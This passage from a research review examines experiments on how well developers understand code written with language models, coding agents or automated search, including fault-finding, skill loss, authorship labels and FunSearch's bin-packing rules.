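The evidence has a large gap for long programs. The longest program in the experiments on indentation, conditions, confusing patterns and repetition described above had 125 lines. Observational studies of people working on large systems don't compare different structures for the same program. A code generator could help fill the gap by producing several versions of a 5,000-line program that behave identically, some with clean interfaces and some with hidden connections. Researchers could then give developers a week with one version and ask them to predict the effects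 of changes.

Until then, the most promising help for readers may be guidance on where to start. Kuang and colleagues describe an attempt to have language models write guided tours of a code base for new developers. The explanations lacked priorities, context and links between parts, and often repeated the comments. Those models are now out of date, and newer ones may do better. The add-on that shows experts' eye movements avoids the problem by relying on people who already know the code, but a newly generated program may not yet have any such experts.

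## What readers lose when they did not write the code

Storey's account of cognitive debt is based on the idea that people come to understand code by writing it. Recent experiments help to show how much writing code adds to understanding, and whether a good text can make up for not having written it.

If reading the code is enough to understand it, its writers should start ahead but other readers should soon catch up. If familiar patterns matter most, someone who didn't write the code should do nearly as well as the writer when the code is ordinary. If Naur is right, the gap should last longer, especially on questions about why the code was written as it was.

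### Finding faults in self-written, model-assisted and unseen code

Oertel and colleagues tested 35 students, academics and professional developers on three small Java tasks. The tasks were to remove the line break at the end of a text, turn a percentage into a grade, and calculate an invoice. Each person solved one task alone, solved another with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. In this crossover design, everyone goes through every condition, so differences in ability largely cancel out. The researchers also varied the order of the tasks and which task went with which condition.

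Participants revised their solutions until the code passed a set of tests. They didn't know that the study was about comprehension, because knowing might have led them to study the code unusually closely. The researchers then planted faults in each person's two solutions and in a ready-made solution to the task that the person had read about but not solved. Participants had to find the faults by reading the code.

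| | Self-written | Model-assisted | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Estimated seconds per fault found | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of marked places that weren't faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The seconds per fault come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks. Unseen code took about 2.7 times as long per fault as self-written code. One sentence in the paper reverses this comparison, but the results table shows that self-written code was the fastest. The difference between self-written and model-assisted code was much smaller and only just statistically significant.

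The share of faults found exaggerates the disadvantage of unseen code. The unseen code contained five faults and the other solutions contained four, so that participants wouldn't rely on a fixed number. In total, participants found 124 faults in self-written code, 112 in model-assisted code and 117 in unseen code. Someone who stopped looking after finding four would have scored 100 percent on their own code but only 80 percent on the unseen code. The time participants took and the places they wrongly marked as faults are better evidence that they understood the unseen code less well.

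The unseen code in this experiment came closest to a program without an author, because its readers had not helped produce it and had nobody to ask about it. A language model had written two of the three unseen solutions, and the third came from a public Java library. One participant found the unseen code easier than their own generated code and thought this was because a person had written it, although a model had.

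A real program without an author would probably be harder to understand. These readers had a description of what the code should do, and each solution was a single method in an ordinary style. A program produced by search may have no description beyond its score, and it may contain hundreds of methods.

The readers of unseen code also hadn't worked on the problem. Participants who used the model had spent an average of 14 and a half minutes writing prompts, judging answers and testing the result, which seems to have given them much of the understanding that people get from writing code themselves. But in an exploratory analysis, those who had kept more of the model's lines or copied more of the task description into their prompts found faults more slowly, and those who had done both were especially slow.

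### Memory and the cost of generating code

Participants said that remembering the original code led them to 59 percent of the faults they found in self-written code, compared with 34 percent in model-assisted code. Five participants also thought that the mistakes they made while programming had taught them where to look. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment may partly measure recall instead of comprehension.

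The experiment may overstate how well people find real faults in their own code, because it used planted ones. If a researcher changes ">=" to ">", the person who wrote the code may remember the original and notice the change without thinking about the logic. If the writer had typed ">" by mistake, they would remember it as correct, so memory would not help them find the fault.

Memory also fades, and these participants looked for faults in the same session they wrote the code in. Some of the advantage may last longer. The Microsoft engineers in the 2006 survey by LaToza, Venolia and DeLine reported much less trouble understanding their own old code than other people's.

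Programming took an average of 14 minutes 31 seconds with the model and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. The later search for faults took only 30 seconds longer after programming with the model, but participants missed 20 percent of the faults instead of 11.5 percent. One participant described accepting the model's code once it passed the tests as "a problem for my future self". The experiment can't show how large that problem becomes when a program has many methods that affect one another.

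The results may also depend on the model, Qwen3-32B, which is fairly small and ran with its reasoning mode off so that it would answer faster. When the researchers gave it only the description of the grade task, its first attempt failed all ten times. Participants therefore had to correct it, which probably made them think about the code. A better model would give people less to correct, so they might learn less, but its code might also be closer to what they expect. Oertel and colleagues consider both outcomes possible.

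### Questions about code people had just produced

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared a coding agent, which edits files itself, with a deliberately limited chatbot. The chatbot couldn't see the user's code and gave only general examples of up to five lines. Both used GPT-4.1. The participants, 54 computer science students, had 50 minutes to build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and two moves per turn.

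They then answered 12 questions about their own code without access to it, apart from short extracts in some questions. For each question, they had to identify which functions were in the code, pick which of two equivalent extracts came from it, say what an extract was for, or predict how the website would behave after a particular change.

Students who had used the agent scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, conventionally a large effect. Some of this gap is unsurprising, because people who typed a function's name are more likely to remember it. But agent users also did worse on questions about the purpose of an extract they could see. Only questions about the effects of a change showed no clear gap, which fits the view that people can work out behaviour from the text, at least for a few lines on the screen.

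Reviewing the agent's work carefully didn't fully make up for not writing the code. Seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file had an average comprehension score of 78 percent, compared with 62 percent for six students who accepted changes automatically by sending the next prompt. The careful reviewers already knew somewhat more about web programming, but they still scored below the chatbot group's average.

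Agent users recognized they understood their code less well, but still preferred the agent. Several said using it took almost no thought. With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced websites about as good as those of more knowledgeable students, but understood their sites less well. A working program is therefore weak evidence that the person who submitted it understands it.

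Memory can't fully explain the gap, because another experiment found one even when people could look at their code. In *More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026), 69 people (47 students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers) each did two programming tasks, one with any AI tools they liked and one without. They had up to 75 minutes for each task, such as adding features to a 113-line version of the game Snake.

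After each task, a language model generated questions about the code the participant had just produced. The researchers removed the trivial and meaningless ones and marked the answers without knowing whether the participant had used AI. Participants had 20 minutes to answer and could consult their code, but not the web or an AI tool.

The median participant completed 84 percent of the task with AI and 35 percent without it. The median share of correct answers was 87.5 percent with AI and 100 percent without it. After adjustment for the task and participants' experience, AI use lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points. The true effect may be larger, because many people without AI got every question right and couldn't have scored higher.

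The loss was greatest on the task where AI helped most, which was writing a set of tests from scratch. Twelve master's students did this task, either with or without AI. With AI, median completeness rose from 42.5 to 100 percent, but the median share of correct answers fell from 100 to 67 percent. With so few students, the size of the drop in correct answers is very uncertain.

Some questions were about where the code did something, and others were about its logic or the reasons for a choice. The effect was statistically significant only for the second kind. Naur would have expected this, but the estimates for the two kinds overlap too much to show a real difference between them.

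Questions about reasons are also hard to mark when a model wrote the code. A participant who is asked why a program stores its data in a list can look at the code and think of a good reason, even if nobody considered an alternative. The researchers would probably mark this answer as correct, so the experiment may underestimate how often participants didn't know the reason for a choice.

### Learning less from the work

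People who delegate coding may also learn less of what would help them read other programs. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 people who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant that had access to their code and could write complete solutions.

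On a later quiz about Trio, taken without AI, the assisted group scored 4.15 points out of 27 lower than the unassisted group. They also hadn't finished the earlier coding significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The gap was largest for questions about finding faults and smallest for questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the unassisted group became better at finding faults because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. Similarly, some of Oertel's participants believed their mistakes had helped them.

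Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write all the code and averaged 39 percent. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood the result, and averaged 86 percent. Seven asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves, and averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so the more curious or capable ones may have chosen different approaches from the rest.

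The quiz tested knowledge of a library, so it doesn't show how well people understood their own programs. But such knowledge lets readers recognize patterns in code. If people learn fewer patterns because models write the code, they will recognize fewer when they read machine-generated programs.

### Giving the code to another developer

All these experiments tested the people who had produced the code or, in one of the three conditions of the fault-finding experiment, compared them with outsiders. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) examined whether developers who take over someone else's code have more trouble with it if that person wrote it with AI. Of the 151 participants, 95 percent were professional developers.

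In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, producing 39 solutions with AI assistants and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 different developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. The median time to extend the code was 136 minutes if it had been written with AI and 173 if it had not. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.56), and the quality of the extended code didn't differ significantly either.

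This doesn't show that the two kinds of code were equally easy to work with. The plausible range for the difference in median time is from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The researchers had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to reliably detect a medium-sized effect, so with 75 they could reliably detect only a large one. Nearly half of all participants also interrupted their work, and many of the recorded times were participants' own estimates.

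The times also leave out anyone who gave up. The researchers assigned 225 people to the second phase, but only a third submitted an extension that passed the tests. Many of the others may never have opened the code, since this was common in the first phase. If some gave up because they couldn't understand it, the experiment would not have measured the most serious effect.

A person had worked on every solution these developers received. The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and most people in the AI group used code completion or a chat tool. A few relied heavily on generated code, but nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about code that nobody read before passing it on.

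The developer of one solution pushed the AI as far as possible and added 10,788 lines, while nobody in the group without AI added more than 660. About 90 percent of those lines were comments, tests and a large styling library. The program received the second-highest score of the first phase on CodeHealth, a commercial metric that lowers a file's score for patterns known to make code hard to maintain. CodeHealth averages scores across files, so a program can score well and still contain far more text than the next developer wants to read.

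### Giving the code to an AI agent

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-written code with human-written code, but AI agents did all the follow-up tasks. The experiment appears to be the same as the one in *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026.

The researchers started with real software projects and 1,377 tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. For each task, they proceeded as follows:

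1. They removed the contents of the functions that the task would affect, leaving only the names and inputs.
2. An agent wrote new contents that passed the project's existing tests, but didn't yet solve the task.
3. The same agent then tried to solve the task twice, starting once from its own version and once from the original human version.
4. The project's tests decided whether each attempt had succeeded.

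The team used four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and four collections of tasks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, agents solved fewer tasks when they started from agent-written code. They solved more in three and the same number in one. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on a collection of relatively large changes.

Complexity metrics mostly failed to explain which tasks went wrong. Agents were more likely to fail only on the agent-written version if that version checked its inputs or handled errors differently from the human one. This invented function looks up a price:

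```python
def price_of(item, prices):
    return prices[item]
```

An agent might instead write `return prices.get(item, 0)`. Both versions return the right price for every item in the list, so both pass a test that looks up only those items. For an unknown item, the original stops with an error, while the agent's version returns 0. Suppose the next task is to warn customers when they order an item that isn't in the list. A developer who expects an error will write code that shows the warning when the error occurs. With the agent's version, the warning will never appear, and the customer will be offered the item for free.

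This kind of difference could mislead people too, because each version is short and clear. But it explains only part of the result. A language model attributed about one in five of the failures that Patel and colleagues examined to such a difference.

The comparison may also favour the human code. People wrote the follow-up tasks and their tests for projects that contained the human version, so code that handles errors in a different but reasonable way could fail those tests. The agents may also have seen some of the human code in training. Agents and people may have trouble with different code, but the researchers left out human follow-up work because they would have had to recruit many developers.

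### The writer's advantage and the quality of the text

The experiments measured different things, so their results need not conflict. People understood their code less well after using AI, which concerns the writer's advantage. This is what a person gains from having produced the code, such as memories of failed attempts and discarded alternatives. Other developers had no detectable trouble with AI-assisted code, but that result concerns the quality of the text, meaning how well someone who didn't write the code can understand it.

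Four quantities help to separate the two. Each letter stands for how well a person understands a program on some test:

| | Person who produced it | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by hand | A | B |
| Code written with a model | C | D |

The advantage of having written code by hand is A − B, and the advantage of having produced it with a model is C − D. The difference in the quality of the text is D − B, which is positive if strangers understand the model-assisted code better. The gap between people who wrote their code and people who used a model is then:

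A − C = (A − B) − (C − D) − (D − B)

A and C can differ even if strangers understand both kinds of code equally well. For example, if the test scores are A = 90, C = 80 and B = D = 65, the person who produced the code scores 10 points lower if they used a model, but the next reader scores the same either way.

Oertel and colleagues measured A and C, and their unseen code gives a mixture of B and D. Borg and colleagues compared B with D, because everyone in their second phase was new to the code and lacked whatever the original developers had learned by writing it. Their result is therefore compatible with the fault-finding experiment, but also with a moderate difference in the quality of the text, which they could easily have missed.

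The two effects can work against each other, as in the second task that Balepur and colleagues set their students. The students had 20 minutes to extend their own websites, for example by adding a reset button and another way to win. This time everyone used the limited chatbot. Students who had previously used the agent did slightly better, despite understanding their code less well.

The agent users had started with more complete websites. When the researchers adjusted for this statistically, the students who had used the chatbot all along did better. Students with higher comprehension scores also extended their websites more successfully. Agent users seem to have benefited from better starting code but lost most of that benefit because they understood the code less.

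This explanation is plausible, but the adjustment is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison because the agent affected how complete the first website was. A student who got a poor website even with an agent may have been unusually weak. One agent user described both effects, saying that comments showed where to add features but that not having reviewed all the code made it harder to understand as a whole.

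Improving the code and involving the reader more are therefore separate remedies. People who build code generators can make the code shorter or its error handling more predictable. In the website experiment, agent users whose main program file had fewer lines and a smaller share of comments understood their code better, although more capable students may have asked for less. Clearer code helps every later reader, including those who never met the person who requested it.

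Readers can gain some of the experience of having written a program by working on it, but they can't gain it just by reading, even if the text is excellent. They can predict what a change will do and then try it, or rewrite a small part by hand and compare the two versions. Active study like this may help, judging by the only two participants who questioned the assistant about its code.

When no person has read a program, every reader starts out unfamiliar with it, in position D. The best evidence on how people do in that position comes from single methods with clear descriptions. Repeating Patel and colleagues' experiment with people doing the follow-up tasks would show whether code that agents write alone is harder for people to take over than code written by hand.

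## Whether people read code differently when told a machine wrote it

Beliefs about who wrote a program may affect how people read it, even when those beliefs are wrong. Nearly all the evidence on names, layout and length comes from readers who had no reason to doubt that a person wrote the code. If people look for different faults in code they believe a machine wrote, or dismiss its odd parts sooner, that evidence may not apply to model-written code, even when its style is ordinary.

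A reader who works only from the text of the code should read it the same way whether it is labeled as human or machine-written. A reader who also relies on expectations might read it differently, because people expect different mistakes from a machine than from a person. And a reader who believes that no person wrote the code has less reason to look for what Naur called its theory, the programmer's understanding of what the program does and why it was built that way.

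### Reviewing human code under a false label

If people read model-written code differently from human-written code, the cause could be the code itself, their beliefs about who wrote it, or both. Suppose reviewers spend 40 seconds on a model-written function and 30 on a human-written one. They may distrust the model, or its function may have more comments to read. Researchers can separate these effects by showing people identical code and changing only the label.

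Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, did this with 32 practitioners who averaged seven years in the software industry. They took Python files from two popular open-source projects, using versions from before October 2021 to make sure people had written the code, and shortened them to about 77 lines each. Each participant reviewed four files, spending up to ten minutes on each. In two of the files, a label attributed one or two passages to CodeForgeAI, an invented chatbot. Other participants saw the same passages without a label.

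Participants looked longer at the labelled passages, mainly when the code was more complex. Fixation time on a six-line passage with nested conditions rose from about 15 seconds to 20. On a 25-line passage it rose by 15 seconds, or 60 percent. It changed little on very short or simple passages. The overall effect was clear, but the estimates for individual passages were very uncertain because people read at different speeds.

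Saccade length didn't change. Khojah and colleagues treat short saccades as a sign of thorough reading, so they conclude that participants spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. But someone who read every line twice at the usual pace would double their fixation time and leave their average saccade length unchanged. Participants may have read the labelled code more thoroughly in a way this measure can't detect.

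The design rules out differences in the code as an explanation for the extra time, but the label also highlighted the passage and displayed a prompt that readers could compare with the code. Some of the extra time may have come from the highlighting or the comparison rather than from beliefs about machines. A label of the same size that named a human author and described the task would have been a better control.

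In interviews, 20 participants said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The other 12 had changed their criteria. Those who trusted language models more tended to look for poor style, while those who trusted them less checked the logic.

Some participants also interpreted complexity differently depending on who wrote the code. A game developer said of strangely complex human code that "there's probably a reason behind it", but found such complexity suspicious in an AI-written function. Either assumption can mislead someone reading a program produced by search. Looking for a reason behind the robot program's thirty right turns could waste hours, but the odd comparisons of digits in FunSearch's cap-set program, which a reader who expected no reason might have skipped, led mathematicians to a symmetry.

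### Repairing code from an early Copilot

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang, Chen and colleagues gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java projects containing faulty code written by GitHub Copilot, with 20 minutes to repair each. They told half the participants where the code came from. Of the 14 they didn't tell, 11 never realized that a model had written it.

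The table shows the main differences between the two groups. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if knowing the code's origin had no effect.

| Measure | Told | Not told | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of faults fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.04 |
| Searches for where code is defined or used, per task | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.08 |
| Seconds of saccades per task | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.08 |
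| Seconds of fixations per task | 254 | 207 | 0.05 |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.04 |
| Uses of Copilot per task | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.09 |

The informed participants repaired more faults and reported working harder. They also seem to have searched more, but the evidence for this is weaker. Tang and colleagues made about two dozen such comparisons, so chance alone would probably produce about one p-value below 0.05. They found several, so it is less likely that all the differences are due to chance, but any single one could be.

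It's also unclear why the informed group did better. Participants could use Copilot during the repairs, and the informed group used it nearly twice as often, so some of their success may have come from the tool. Knowing that a machine wrote the code may also have helped them anticipate the kind of fault to look for, which a false label on human code can't do.

The recordings date from 2022, and the model made mistakes typical of the time. In one task, Copilot wrote the answers to the examples into the program instead of calculating them. These fixed numbers confused a participant, who thought they must have some special meaning. In another task, it gave a lion feathers. Current models make far fewer mistakes this obvious, so an experiment with their code might show a smaller or different benefit.

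### The prompt as evidence of intent

Khojah and colleagues had added prompts to their labels mainly to make the labels look realistic, but 14 of the 32 participants used the prompts in their reviews. Seven treated the prompt as documentation, usually reading it first to learn what the code was for. Five treated it as a requirement, looking back and forth between prompt and code to check that they matched, and two used it both ways.

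One of the labelled functions shows how a prompt can help. In simplified form, it was:

```python
def celsius_to_kelvin(celsius, interval):
    """Convert Celsius to Fahrenheit."""
    if interval:
        return celsius
    return celsius + 273.15
```

If "interval" is true, the number is a difference between two temperatures, which is the same in Celsius and Kelvin. The description in the second line contradicts the function's name. The displayed prompt asked for a conversion to Kelvin, so a reviewer who treated it as a requirement had another reason to think the description was wrong and the calculation was right.

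Like the names in replaceChars, a prompt used as documentation can mislead readers, because the model may have generated a different program from the one the prompt describes. Khojah and colleagues didn't test whether either way of using the prompt helped people find faults.

Tang and colleagues also believe that informed participants paid more attention to the prompts, which appeared as comments in the code. The evidence is weak (p = 0.09), and under the paper's definition of the measure, the result would mean that they paid less attention. The evidence is clearer that informed participants spent less time on the document describing the task (49 seconds, compared with 67).

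Readers who rely on the prompt in this way can miss a fault. In the zoo project, the prompt described a way to create a lion from its name alone. The task document also specified that a new lion's conservation status should be "Vulnerable", but Copilot's code set it to something else. A reader who checked the code only against the prompt would have found nothing wrong, because the prompt didn't mention conservation status.

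The experiment by Khojah and colleagues used invented prompts, since people had written all the code. Participants who used the prompts to judge what someone had wanted were relying on a request that nobody had made, and they had no way to know this. A reader of a real project would also have difficulty telling if someone had attached the wrong prompt or left out later messages that changed the request.

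One developer quoted in *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) wanted a tool to show which prompts had generated which code. But the developers in the paper disagreed about whether a history of the conversation with the AI would change how they reviewed the code.

### Labels on patches before language models

Two earlier experiments concerned automated program repair, in which software generates patches (small changes that fix faults). In Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, ten students reviewed six patches to a Java program of about 300,000 lines while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written four of the patches and a repair tool the other two. Regardless of their true source, the researchers randomly attributed three patches to a tool and three to an invented programmer.

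The label did not significantly affect how long students took (about 350 seconds per patch in both cases) or how often they judged a patch correctly. They accepted 60 percent of patches labelled as machine-written and 52 percent of those labelled as human-written, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The label did seem to change what readers looked at. They spent more of their time on the tests when the patch was labeled as machine-written, and more on the surrounding code when it was labeled as human-written. The paper reports this shift as statistically significant, although the main test result it prints corresponds to a p-value of about 0.2. Checking the tests would make sense for a patch from a repair tool, because such tools often produced patches that passed the available tests without properly fixing the fault.

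The students rated patches labeled as human-written as more readable, but those labeled as machine-written as better overall, and they were more willing to give a critical task to the tool.

In *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) put 37 students in an fMRI scanner to review 60 proposed code changes. Each change came with a photograph of a man or a woman, or a picture of a computer, and different students saw the same change with different pictures. The code averaged fewer than nine lines, of which about three had changed, and students had 25 seconds to accept or reject each change.

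| Apparent author | Accepted | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 78.0% | 21.7 |
| Man | 79.7% | 21.7 |
| Woman | 84.4% | 20.8 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that people are biased against machines. Participants accepted changes attributed to machines about 4 percentage points less often than changes attributed to people, averaged over the two human labels. But most of that gap comes from the high acceptance rate for changes attributed to women. The acceptance rates for changes attributed to machines and to men differed by only 1.7 points, which chance could easily produce with about 570 decisions per label.

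The students' comments show a clearer bias. The comments described the supposedly machine-generated changes as worse 23 times and as better 8 times, although people had written all the changes. Yet only four of the 37 students said they would consider whether a change came from a person or a machine.

The brain scans can't help explain this because the published analysis compares activity for changes attributed to women and to men, but not for changes attributed to machines and to people.

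### Where the experiments agree and differ

None of the four experiments found that the apparent or known origin of code changed the average length of saccades. This suggests that people scan code in much the same way whoever they think wrote it. When the label had an effect, it changed how long people looked or what they looked at besides the code, such as tests or prompts.

People also seem to be poor judges of how a label affects them. In the experiment by Khojah and colleagues, even participants who said they had treated all code alike tended to give the labelled passages a quick extra check.

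The results for time differ, but they may be compatible. Khojah and colleagues found hardly any effect on very short passages, and the code changes shown in the scanner were also very short. Students in the scanner used nearly all of their 25 seconds, which left little room for a difference. Bertram and colleagues used longer patches, but with ten students they could have missed a moderate effect.

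The experiments disagree most about performance. Tang and colleagues found that participants who were told where the code came from fixed more faults, while Bertram and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy. The tasks differed, though, because Tang's participants repaired code that a model got wrong and Bertram's judged finished patches. Only Tang and colleagues gave participants true information about the code's origin.

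Attitudes may also have changed since 2020. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code. A sentence above each piece stated whether its author had used AI. This disclosure had no detectable effect on the engineers' ratings of the code, including its readability, or on how many comments they left. They did rate identical code higher when its author had a senior job title.

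Almost all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, which may be why they didn't penalize others for doing the same. The sentence also described AI as an assistant to a named person, who remained responsible for the code. Some engineers may not have noticed the sentence. The result is therefore weak evidence of how people would read a program that no person had written or checked.

### Whether longer looking means better understanding

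Khojah and colleagues planted faults in their files but didn't score whether participants found them. The extra time could mean participants checked the code more carefully, but people also look longer when they are confused. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, participants spent the most time on the unseen code, which they understood least.

Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work that found a correlation between time spent looking at faulty code and the number of faults found. This correlation doesn't show that looking longer helps, because people naturally look longer at a fault once they notice it. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the informed participants looked longer and fixed more faults, but they also used Copilot more.

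Reviewers say they are more careful with code written by AI. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), and 61 percent said they required more evidence before approving a change written by AI. If they were still unsure at the end of a review, 44 percent would block a change written by AI, compared with 19 percent for one written by a person. Some would pause a review because nobody clearly owned the code, 29 percent if AI had written it and 15 percent if a person had.

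These answers describe what people believe they do. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and others that measured decisions. In it, 385 developers chose whether to accept correct and incorrect revisions labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Khojah and colleagues found that looking time also increased most for complex code, so the extra time may not make up for the difficulty.

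## What happened when people tried to understand programs produced by search

The code in most of the experiments so far came from people or from language models answering a request. A few researchers have tested people on code produced by search or tried to explain it themselves, starting with small bug fixes.

### Answering questions about evolved bug fixes

*A Human Study of Patch Maintainability* (Fry, Landau and Weimer, 2012) compared bug fixes written by people with fixes from GenProg, an automated search that alters a faulty program until it passes a set of tests. It covered 40 patches for 32 bugs in six large open-source programs.

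Participants read 50-line extracts of C code and answered a question about one line in each, such as what value a variable would have there or what conditions had to hold for the program to reach it. They had no time limit but couldn't run the code. The researchers recruited 157 people, most of them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and excluded those who scored below 34.7 percent. The results cover only the remaining 102, who could already cope with this kind of code.

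Each extract contained either the original faulty code, a human patch that developers had kept, a human patch they had later undone, a machine patch, or the same machine patch with generated documentation. A second tool wrote this documentation by working out how the patch changed the program's behaviour. The documentation described what the patch did, but not why. The human patches came with any notes their developers had written about the change.

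Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the types of patch, but the time people took to reach a correct answer did. Compared with the original code, they took 20.9 percent longer with the accepted human patches and 10.6 percent less time with the documented machine patches. The paper describes the gap between these figures as 31.5 percent less time, but both are relative to the original code. Relative to the human patches, people took about 26 percent less time with the machine patches. This difference was only just significant (p < 0.048).

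The documentation may account for much of the result. Fry and colleagues didn't add generated documentation to the human patches, so the experiment can't show whether evolved code is easier to follow than human code that is documented equally well.

Readers' confidence in their answers correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.18), as did their ratings of how maintainable the code was (0.13). Across the whole study, 57 percent of answers were correct. Only 20 percent were correct for an extract with a short, neatly indented patch that was almost half comments, while 75 percent were correct for another with terse names and no comments.

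### Fixes that pass the tests and are still wrong

One of the study's own examples shows how little these questions may reveal. A function in the programming language PHP compares two texts, and a bug made it treat "abc" and "abcde" as equal. A developer fixed this by deleting three lines that shortened the comparison. GenProg instead changed a different function, which trims unwanted characters such as spaces from the end of a text. In Python, the original trimming code would be roughly:

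```python
while text and text[-1] in unwanted:
    text = text[:-1]
```

GenProg's version amounts to this:

```python
text = text[:-1]
```

The original code removes characters for as long as they are unwanted. Judging by the lines printed in the paper, the patched version removes exactly one character, whatever it is, so it would turn "hello" into "hell". It still passed the test for the bug and PHP's 8,471 other tests, and Fry and colleagues treat the two fixes as functionally equivalent. The generated comment accurately describes the code as reducing the length by one.

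Participants answered questions about this documented patch 6 percent more accurately than questions about the original code, while the developer's patch made almost no difference. A reader could correctly give the length of the text after the change without noticing that the function no longer trims properly. Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, point out that the 2012 study didn't consider whether the patches were correct.

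In one experiment, twelve doctoral students with programming experience tried to fix two bugs, one in a PHP comparison function. Half received only the location of each fault. The other half also received five generated patches for each bug. All five passed the tests, but only one was correct. The researchers warned them that passing the tests didn't guarantee correctness.

The patches didn't lead to more correct fixes or faster ones. The group that had the patches submitted 12 fixes. Seven of these were supplied patches left unchanged, and most of the patches the participants picked were wrong. Participants spent only about a fifth of their time looking at the patches, and most of the rest trying to understand the original program and its fault.

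Participants spent only about 3 percent of their time on the correct patch for the PHP bug and a similar one for the other bug. A person would delete the faulty block of code, as the developer had done. The tool kept the block but added the condition "and not true", so that it could never run. This is easy to follow and has the right effect, but it looks like a mistake. With six people in each group, the experiment can't give reliable success rates, but it shows how oddly written code can put readers off a good solution.

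A larger experiment from 2014, reported in *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, found that generated patches can help people debug. Tao, Kim and colleagues asked 95 students, engineers and online workers to fix five real bugs in Java programs. For each bug, participants saw a highly rated generated patch, a poorly rated one, or only the name of the faulty method. All the patches had passed the tests, and their ratings came from an earlier survey of 85 developers and students.

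| Help provided | Correct fixes | Average time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly rated patch | 71% | 14.7 |
| Name of the faulty method | 48% | 17.3 |
| Poorly rated patch | 33% | 16.3 |

Part of the improvement must come from copying, because the highly rated patch was correct for three of the five bugs. The ratings still support producing code that people can inspect, because people who read the patches could tell apart better and worse ones that the tests didn't distinguish. But participants who received a poor patch did worse than those who received no patch, so many of them evidently didn't see what was wrong with it.

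### A packing program with ten useless lines

While bug fixes make small changes to programs that people wrote, FunSearch produced whole decision rules for packing items into as few bins as possible. Two specialists, Herrmann and Pallez (2025), examined these rules in detail in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* to find out whether experts could understand and learn from them.

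In this version of the problem, items arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next arrives. A standard rule called BestFit puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least free space. FirstFit uses the first bin with enough room, and WorstFit uses the partly filled bin with the most room. FunSearch started from BestFit and searched for a function that scores every available bin. The item goes into the bin with the highest score.

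Herrmann and Pallez call the easier of the two main programs c12. FunSearch developed it for bins that hold 150 units and items whose sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. The score depends only on how much space the bin would have left:

| Space left after packing | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
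| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when one bin has 65 units free, another has 75, and a third is empty. The item would leave 5, 15 or 90 units free, which c12 scores as 2, 0.97 and 0.99, so it puts the item in the first bin. If that bin weren't available, c12 would use the empty bin rather than leave 15 units in the second.

Opening a new bin when an old one has room looks wasteful. But no item is smaller than 20, so nothing can ever fill a gap of 15. Here is what happens if bin A has 75 units free and items of 60, 72 and 85 arrive in that order:

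| Item | BestFit | c12 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Bin A, 15 left | New bin B, 90 left |
| 72 | New bin B, 78 left | Bin A, 3 left |
| 85 | New bin C, 65 left | Bin B, 5 left |

BestFit has now used three bins, and c12 has used two. BestFit can still use the space in bins B and C, so it has wasted only the 15 units in bin A. Both of c12's bins are finished, with only 8 units wasted in total.

The strategy helps only if enough items follow. If the sequence stopped after the first item, c12 would have opened a bin unnecessarily. In simulations by Herrmann and Pallez, c12 did worse than BestFit on average with fewer than 90 items, but used about 2 percent fewer bins with 500.

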